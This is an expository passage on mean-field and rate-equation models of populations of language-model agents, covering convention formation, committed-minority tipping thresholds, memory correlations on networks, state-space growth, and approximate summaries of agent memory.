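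The critical population size probably depends on how close the equation's path comes to the boundary between the two outcomes. If agents have no initial preference, the share choosing A in their first interaction varies by about 5 percentage points from run to run with 100 agents, but by only 0.5 points with 10,000. These differences can push a small population across the boundary. A single agent's preference may not predict which option wins in a large population. For example, Llama agents with empty memories prefer "straight" to "gay", but in groups of six or more the bias reverses.

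Large Llama populations never settle on one convention for two of the word pairs. For "less" and "more", both conventions are unstable, with dissent growing at rates of 0.207 and 0.169, so it doubles every three or four interactions per agent. Both the equation and the simulations give a lasting mixture. For "old" and "young", one convention is unstable and the other is borderline. Small populations can still reach consensus by chance, but the time this takes rises steeply with population size. For "less" and "more", Passaro and colleagues found an average of 955 rounds with 100 agents and about 189,000 with 200, where a round is as many interactions as there are agents.

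### Adding committed agents

Committed agents need only one more term. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) let committed agents make up a fraction p of the population and ordinary agents the remaining 1 − p. The equation for the ordinary agents becomes

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i·x_j·P_k(i, j) + p Σ_i x_i·Q_k(i)

where Q_k(i) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting a committed agent. In the one-interaction example, an agent in AB that meets an agent committed to B moves to BB with probability 0.9 and stays in AB with probability 0.1. The committed agents' own records never change, so they need no equation.

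The same example shows why the share of committed agents needed to overturn a consensus can depend on which consensus it is. Agents committed to A overturn a consensus on B only if they make up more than one ninth of the population. If they make up 5 percent, ordinary agents end up saying A 42 percent of the time, and no consensus forms. But any number of agents committed to B can overturn a consensus on A, because that consensus is already unstable.

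Flint and colleagues calculated thresholds for every pair from a set of eight emotion words, again allowing agents only two words at a time. They used four models and shortened the agents' memory to three interactions, which leaves 85 states. The table shows results for a DeepSeek model.

| Established word | Promoted word | Committed agents needed | Needed in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
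| Sadness | Joy | 3% | more than 63% |
| Joy | Anger | 21% | 29% |
| Trust | Anticipation | none | no number is enough |

With a small Llama model, the conventions "trust" and "anticipation" were both unstable. Even the smallest committed group could destroy a consensus on either word, but no group could establish a stable consensus on the other word.

To check the equation, Flint and colleagues simulated populations that started with a consensus on "green" and faced agents committed to other colours. For all four models, the thresholds approached the predicted values as the population grew. The thresholds could vary substantially from run to run in small populations, which Flint and colleagues attribute partly to strong correlations between agents' memories.

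### When memories are correlated

Even with memory added to the state, the equation multiplies x_i by x_j, which treats the records of two agents that meet as independent. But if the agents have met before, their records may contain matching entries, AB in one and BA in the other. Their other entries may also be correlated, because what each agent said in that meeting influenced the other's later choices.

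In a fully mixed population of 24, an agent has a 20 percent chance of being paired next with one of its last five partners. With 10,000 agents, the chance is 0.05 percent. But if each agent has only four possible partners, the chance is 76 percent regardless of population size.

Passaro and colleagues used the stored policies in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on several kinds of network. In one kind, links were random except that every agent had the same number of partners. With four partners each, QwQ populations took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to reach consensus as fully mixed ones. In populations of 10,000, this slowdown shrank as the number of partners grew (see table).

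| Partners per agent | Chance that the next partner is among the last five | Largest slowdown for any QwQ word pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 12.2 times |
| 16 | 28% | at most 1.8 times |
| 256 | 2% | at most 1.05 times |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations were also generally slower with fewer partners. Llama populations could be slower or faster, depending on the word pair.

Giving each agent its own equations would not predict these slowdowns. Passaro and colleagues write down such a theory, which accounts for who can meet whom but still treats neighbours' records as independent. If everyone has four partners and starts with an empty record, all the agents' equations are identical and reduce to the fully mixed equation, so the predicted slowdown is zero.

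Correlations can also change which word wins. With GPT-4o, "she" beat "he" in 95 percent of fully mixed runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with larger populations. When each agent had four partners, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 percent with 10,000 and all runs with 100,000. "Tall" won at least 99.5 percent of fully mixed runs against "short" but at most 5.5 percent on the four-partner network. For both pairs, either convention is stable in the fully mixed equation, so the network could reverse the winner by changing how the population develops early in the run. The "he" and "she" results show that a larger population does not always make a mean-field approximation more accurate.

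To isolate the effect of repeated meetings, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every interaction while keeping each agent's number of links the same. With this reshuffling, if all agents have the same number of links, they meet as they would in a fully mixed population, and the original rate equation applies. On a network where a few agents had many links, reshuffling shortened the median time to consensus in 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, lengthened it in three and left it unchanged in eight. The typical reduction was 14 percent, but it was 45 percent for the ten slowest combinations. Agents with fixed neighbours can maintain a local agreement that conflicts with the rest of the population, which delays consensus.

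The opposite happened for Llama with "young" and "old". At 1,000 agents or more, fully mixed populations never reached consensus, but those with four fixed partners per agent always did, in a median of 64 to 79 rounds. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links, no run reached consensus at any of these sizes. Repeated meetings between the same agents allowed a consensus that the rate equation would rule out.

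A longer memory also makes correlations more likely. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks, where each agent had three partners, the chance that an agent remembered its next partner was 56 percent with a memory of two interactions and 98 percent with a memory of ten. This may be one reason the effect of memory length depended on the network.

Passaro and colleagues suggest a pair approximation, which would track the joint states of linked agents instead of assuming that they are independent. With 1,365 memory states, there are about 930,000 unordered pairs of states. The approximation would still leave out correlations among three or more agents.

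### How quickly the number of states grows

With W words and a memory of H interactions, each remembered interaction can take W² forms. Adding up all records of every length from zero to H gives

(W^(2H+2) − 1)/(W² − 1)

memory states. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to read the policy for all of them at ten states per second.

| Words | Interactions remembered | Memory states | Time to read the policy |
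|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 85 | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 5 | 1,365 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 5 | 66,430 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 10 | 1.4 million | 1.6 days |
| 10 | 5 | 10 billion | 32 years |
| 2 | 20 | 1.5 trillion | 4,600 years |

The original language-model experiments used ten words and a memory of five, so the full equation would need ten billion variables. With ten words and a memory of ten, as in some of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's runs, it would need about 10²⁰. A simulation can use fewer, because it needs policies only for the records that occur.

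The modeller also cannot reuse a policy when the words change. Flint and colleagues point out that replacing even one word can alter the model's choices for an otherwise identical record. Testing the eight emotion words two at a time requires 28 sets of 85 states, or 2,380 readings for each model. Offering all eight at once would require about 266,000. Mixing different models in one population requires far fewer extra readings, since each additional model adds only one set of states.

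These counts assume that agents store only the words they said and heard. Flint and colleagues also tested agents that exchanged and remembered short justifications. Larger populations again chose the same word more consistently, but the results were harder to connect to the rate equation. If a justification has 20 tokens and each can be any of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible justifications for a single interaction.

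## Whether finite states can stand in for unlimited or searchable memory

Long memories and free text soon produce more memory states than any computer could list. But a modeller can treat different memories as one state if they lead to the same behaviour. How much this helps depends on which differences between memories could affect later behaviour.

### When two histories count as one state

A history is a complete record of what an agent has observed and done. Two histories are equivalent if, for every possible sequence of future inputs, they give the same probabilities for everything the agent might do. Each class of equivalent histories is one state. The class predicts the agent's behavior as well as the whole history does, and the current class, next input and next action together determine the next class. If there are infinitely many classes, an observer cannot keep any finite-state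 description of the agent up to date from inputs and actions alone.

The idea goes back to a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, about machines that read a string of symbols and answer yes or no. Two strings are equivalent if each continuation leads to the same answer for both. A finite machine can answer correctly for every string if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. For example, a machine that checks whether a binary number is divisible by 3 needs three states, one for each remainder, however long the number is.

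Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies structure in random processes, uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, group a process's histories by the probabilities they give for all futures and call each group a causal state. According to *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010), the set of causal states can be discrete, fractal or continuous. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extend the definition to processes that respond to inputs, as agents do. They prove that causal states store the least information of all descriptions that predict equally well and that an observer can update in the same way.

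An agent's behavior can depend on the distant past even if the agent has few states. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a device that receives a stream of 0s and 1s and has only two states, which track whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s since the last 0. It copies its input in the even state and outputs a random digit in the odd state. A fixed-length window of its past is not always enough to tell which it will do, because a run of 1s can be any length.

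The number of classes can also exaggerate how complicated an agent is. Another of their examples has two internal modes. In mode A, the device copies its input, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In mode B, it either copies its input and stays in B, or outputs the opposite digit and moves to A, again with equal probability. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs knows the device is in mode A just after it outputs an opposite digit. From then on, the chance that the next digit is opposite is 0, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, rising with each copied digit. There are therefore infinitely many classes, one for each number of digits copied since the last opposite one. But a modeller who knows about the modes can describe a whole population with a two-state rate equation that tracks only the number of devices in each mode.

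### Counting, windows and lookup

Suppose agents meet repeatedly and each says A or B. A counting agent keeps a tally of every word it has heard. If it has heard A a times and B b times, it says A with probability (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). The order of the words makes no difference, so the agent can store a and b instead of the whole history.

But no finite number of states is enough. As with the plain average of rewards, the more an agent has heard, the less the next word changes its choices. Every pair of counts is therefore a separate class, and the counts have no upper limit. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert left unlimited memory out of their convention experiments because early interactions would have stayed informative forever, so the effect of memory would have depended on the length of the run.

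A window agent uses only the last few words it heard. This is close to fictitious play, the rule that fitted Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents best. Suppose the agent remembers three words and says A with a probability equal to the share of As among them. Written with the oldest word first, the windows AAB and BAA both give a probability of 2/3. If the agent next hears B, the windows become ABB and AAB, which give probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The counts of As and Bs determine the agent's probability of saying A but not its next state, because they don't show which word will drop out.

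An exact description must therefore include the order of the words. With two words and a window of five, this requires 32 states, compared with six if only the counts mattered. That is still far fewer than the 1,024 full records in the convention game, because under this rule an agent's own past words have no effect. If the agent always says the more common word in its window, 20 states are enough, because some differences between windows never affect its choices. For example, when the last three words are the same, the two older ones can no longer affect any majority.

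A modeller could keep only the counts by assuming a random word drops out each time. In a steady population this gives the right long-run distribution of counts, but after a sudden change the agents forget too gradually. Suppose everyone used to say B and now everyone says A. After ten meetings, a real window of ten contains only As, but a window with random removal still contains 3.5 Bs on average. Replacing the stick-pulling robots' timer with a constant release rate had a similar effect.

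A lookup agent stores a yes-or-no answer to each of n questions and retrieves an answer on request. Any two different sets of answers disagree on at least one question, and a future input could be that question, so all 2ⁿ sets are separate classes. Knowing about hidden modes would not reduce this number, because each mode would have to give a definite answer to every question and so could represent only one set. For 100 questions, the agent needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, although the answers fit into 13 bytes.

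| Agent | Needed to predict the next choice | Needed to predict all later choices | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting agent | Two counts | Two counts | No limit; 501,501 within the first 1,000 meetings |
| Window agent, 20 words | The number of As | The order of all 20 words | About 1 million |
| Lookup agent, 100 questions | One answer | All 100 answers | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

### Memories that fade

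Under exact equivalence, two histories count as different even if the probabilities they lead to differ only in the tenth decimal place. The two-mode device has infinitely many classes, but it spends 99.4 percent of its time in ten of them, so merging the rare ones would hardly affect predictions. Barnett and Crutchfield calculate that the classes carry 2.71 bits of information on average, about as much as six or seven equally likely states.

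Merging also works for agents whose memories fade. For a Q-learner with a = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, all the rewards before the last 44 together carry at most 0.9⁴⁴, or less than 1 percent, of the total weight, so ignoring them changes the value by less than 0.01. If the agent has two actions and β = 3, its choice probability changes by at most 1.5 percentage points, even if one value is too high and the other too low.

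Cutting off the history still leaves many states. If each reward is either 0 or 1, there are 2⁴⁴ possible lists of 44 rewards, or about 18 trillion. Rounding the value itself takes far fewer states. If the modeller rounds it to the nearest multiple of 0.002 after every step, each rounding adds an error of at most 0.001, and every later step multiplies that error by 0.9. The total error never exceeds 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, so 501 states are about as accurate as the 18 trillion lists.

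Both methods depend on old rewards losing their influence quickly. Under the power-law forgetting described earlier, each old reward has little weight, but there are so many that their total weight can remain large.

### Error bounds for approximate summaries

*Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such summaries for an agent that earns rewards from a system it can only partly observe. An information state is a summary of the agent's history that predicts the expected reward from each action and the summary's own next value just as well as the full history does. The full history always meets this definition, but in practice a summary is useful only if it has few possible values.

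An information state can be smaller than a causal state because it can leave out anything that never affects rewards. In one example, a machine wears out over time, but only an inspection reveals its condition. Its condition at the last inspection and the time since then are enough to decide when to inspect it again. This summary works like the age structure used for voters, and a modeller can make it finite by capping the time since the last inspection.

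In an approximate information state, the expected reward can be wrong by up to ε. The predicted probabilities for the summary's next value can also be wrong, as long as the absolute errors add up to no more than δ. In the 2022 version of the work, Subramanian and colleagues prove that an agent planning with such a summary loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ) + γδR/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy based on its full history. R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards, and γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward's value. The second term contains (1 − γ)² because the summary can make a new prediction error at every step, and each error can affect all the rewards that follow.

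Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε and δ are both 0.01. If γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 1.1 out of a possible total of 10. If γ = 0.99, the bound is 101, which exceeds the possible total of 100, so it guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be much smaller, but for agents that plan far ahead, the theorem is useful only if the summary is extremely accurate.

*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the loss is also bounded when the agent prepares for the worst case instead of the average one. It leaves open how to find good summaries for particular applications, other than by rounding the state. Subramanian and colleagues also extend their theory to teams, but the extension compresses only the information that all agents share, so it does not help with large private memories.

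These bounds limit how much reward an agent loses, but not how wrong a forecast of a population can be. If a simplified model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most d, then its forecast for a single agent with a given sequence of inputs is off by at most T × d after T steps. When agents respond to one another, errors about some agents also change the inputs to others. Near a tipping point, even a small error can lead to a forecast of the wrong convention.

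### Memories that agents can search

An agent that searches its memory can bring back an old entry at full strength. An influential early example is *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), which describes a simulated town whose 25 inhabitants ran on a language model. Each inhabitant's memory was a growing list of observations in ordinary language. Before an inhabitant acted, the program scored each entry for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, then put the entries with the highest total scores into the prompt.

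The recency score decayed exponentially, much as a reward loses its weight in a learned value. But an old entry could outrank a new one if it was more important or more relevant. Retrieving an entry restarted its decay. From time to time, the language model drew general conclusions from recent entries and added them to the same list.

Later systems also rewrite and delete entries. In Chhikara and colleagues' *Mem0* (2025), a language model extracts facts from a conversation and compares each one with the most similar facts in the store. It then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or changes nothing. Deletion can reduce the number of classes, because an agent that deletes a fact becomes equivalent to one that never stored it if nothing else in its memory depends on that fact.

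Summaries can also merge histories. But a language model generates text partly at random, so two agents with identical experiences can write different summaries and later behave differently. The modeller therefore has to include the summaries in the state.

A cut-off that works for fading memories can fail for the lookup agent. Suppose one of its 100 questions comes up at random in each round, and the agent then learns and stores the current answer. A model that keeps only the last 44 rounds will lack the answer to 64 percent of the questions. To reduce this to 1 percent, it must keep 459 rounds. If a question comes up only once in 100,000 rounds on average, the model must keep about 460,000 rounds to have a 99 percent chance of including the answer.

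A cut-off can therefore work on average if the modeller knows how often each memory becomes relevant again. But the definition of an approximate information state requires a small error for every history and every input, and a cut-off cannot guarantee this because the next question may be about an entry of any age.

### Experiments with different kinds of memory

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, studied 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents. Each prompt gave the neighbours' current choices and the agent's last few interactions with each of them. The program kept each agent's record of an opponent after the two moved apart and used it again if they met. Even with only one remembered interaction per opponent, and counting only the two players'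 moves, each agent has 5⁹⁹ possible memories, or about 10⁶⁹.

The table shows the average share of agents that cooperated. In one version, each agent's prompt included scores for five personality traits.

| Interactions remembered per opponent | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

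In the version with personalities, agents without memory formed stable cooperative clusters. When agents remembered one interaction, clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed. When they remembered three, the agents scattered and almost all defected. A model that left out these memories would predict the wrong kind of collective behaviour. The averages come from only ten runs per memory length with personalities and three runs per memory length without them, but the differences in the version with personalities are far too large to be chance.

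Hishiki and colleagues attribute the decline to how the language model interprets its record. In the agents' explanations of their choices, sentences about the past became more negative as memory grew longer, even in the first 30 steps. But about half the agents began by defecting, so longer records also contained more defections. To separate the effect of interpretation from that of content, one would have to test the model on records of different lengths with the same proportion of defections.

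*From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) varied the design of memory as well as its length. Two agents running GPT-5.4 mini had to invent a code. In each round, both saw four objects from a set of eight. The sender, which was told the target, sent a short string of letters, and the receiver tried to identify the target. Both then learned the correct answer. Every agent remembered the last 20 rounds, and most designs added a permanent store. The table shows the results with 27 possible messages, averaged over three runs of 200 rounds.

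| Memory beyond the last 20 rounds | Correct answers in the final 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Shared table of successful messages, compiled by the program | 83% |
| None | 66% |
| Private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 65% |
| Ten private slots, at most one changed per round | 53% |
| Ten private slots and a general note | 46% |

Guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. Agents with slots did worse than those with no permanent store, because outdated entries stayed in the slots and conflicted with newer ones. The general note was meant to hold rules about the language, but it stopped changing by round 30 and mostly repeated the instructions.

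The notebook helped more when there were 25 or 64 possible messages. With 25, pairs with notebooks were correct 87 percent of the time and pairs without them 75 percent. With 64, the figures were 76 and 58 percent. With only eight messages for eight objects, both kinds of pair averaged 54 percent over eight runs. An early clash over a message was hard to repair because the agents had no spare messages.

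Remembering more rounds did not make up for lacking a notebook. With 64 messages and no notebook, accuracy was 50, 34, 52 and 52 percent for windows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds. A pair with notebooks reached 94 percent with a window of ten rounds. A notebook can preserve part of the code after the rounds that established it have dropped out of the window. A memory kernel that weights each past round only by its age would not capture this.

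Notebooks could also make a code less stable, because senders sometimes gave an existing message a new meaning that the receiver did not expect. Most of the evidence on window length comes from one run per setting, and all of it comes from pairs. The study shows that the form of memory can matter more than its length, but not how notebooks would affect a large population.

### Every computer is finite

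The distinction between finite and infinite memory can matter in practice even though every agent runs on a computer with limited storage. Such an agent has finitely many states, so a finite-state description always exists. But one megabyte of storage has about 10^2,400,000 possible contents, and nobody could measure a policy for each of them or solve an equation with that many variables. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) limits its analysis to processes with finitely many causal states, but this condition alone does not make a process manageable.

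An infinite number of states, however, may be easy to handle. The counting agent's states form a grid with one axis for each count, and every meeting moves the agent to a neighbouring point. Its policy follows a short formula and changes little between neighbouring points once the counts are large. A modeller can therefore track the density of agents across the grid, much as Hu and colleagues did for learned values. Stored text has no comparable order, since changing one word in a notebook, such as "always" to "never", can reverse what an agent does.

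### Predicting a population without predicting every agent

A population forecast may not need all of an individual's memory, because it has to predict only how many agents will do something, not which ones. Consider a population of lookup agents, each with n questions. Each agent discusses one random question per unit of time, on average, with a random partner. Let yᵢ be the share of agents whose stored answer to question i is yes, and let F(yᵢ) be the average probability that an agent stores yes after discussing it. The mean-field equation is

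dyᵢ/dt = (1/n)[F(yᵢ) − yᵢ]

Each question's equation does not involve the other questions, so 100 questions need 100 variables instead of 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. Someone interested in a single question needs only one variable.

This works only if the questions stay separate. Suppose that agents carry out a plan only if they have stored yes for both "is it safe?" and "is it useful?". In one population, half the agents have stored yes for both questions and the rest have stored no for both. In another, half have stored yes only for the first question and the rest only for the second. Half the agents say yes to each question in both populations, but half will carry out the plan in the first population and none will in the second. A modeller would have to track the answers to each pair of questions, and 100 questions make 4,950 pairs. If changes in those paired answers depend on a third answer, the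 modeller also needs a closure.

The signalling agents might allow an even larger reduction. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10⁶⁰⁰ possible notebooks of 150 words, but only about 1.5 × 10¹¹ codes that assign one of 25 messages to each of eight objects. The number of objects with their own agreed message, from zero to eight, might be enough to predict accuracy. This would require pairs with the same number to be equally likely to gain or lose agreed messages, and the changes of meaning in some notebooks give reason to doubt that.

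Searchable memory adds a risk of modeling error that a large population does not reduce. Imagine two populations in which everyone now says M. One has always said M, while the other said Q until 1,000 rounds ago and still stores entries about Q. The two behave identically until an old task comes up again and agents throughout the second population retrieve those entries. Because the same input affects all of them, the errors of a model that omits the old entries do not average out.

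The earlier test of giving copies of a software agent different pasts also works for whole populations. To test a proposed summary, a modeller can prepare two populations that match on it but differ in their stored memories, then check whether they respond alike to the same inputs. Some of the inputs must be able to bring back old entries, because otherwise the two populations that say M would pass.
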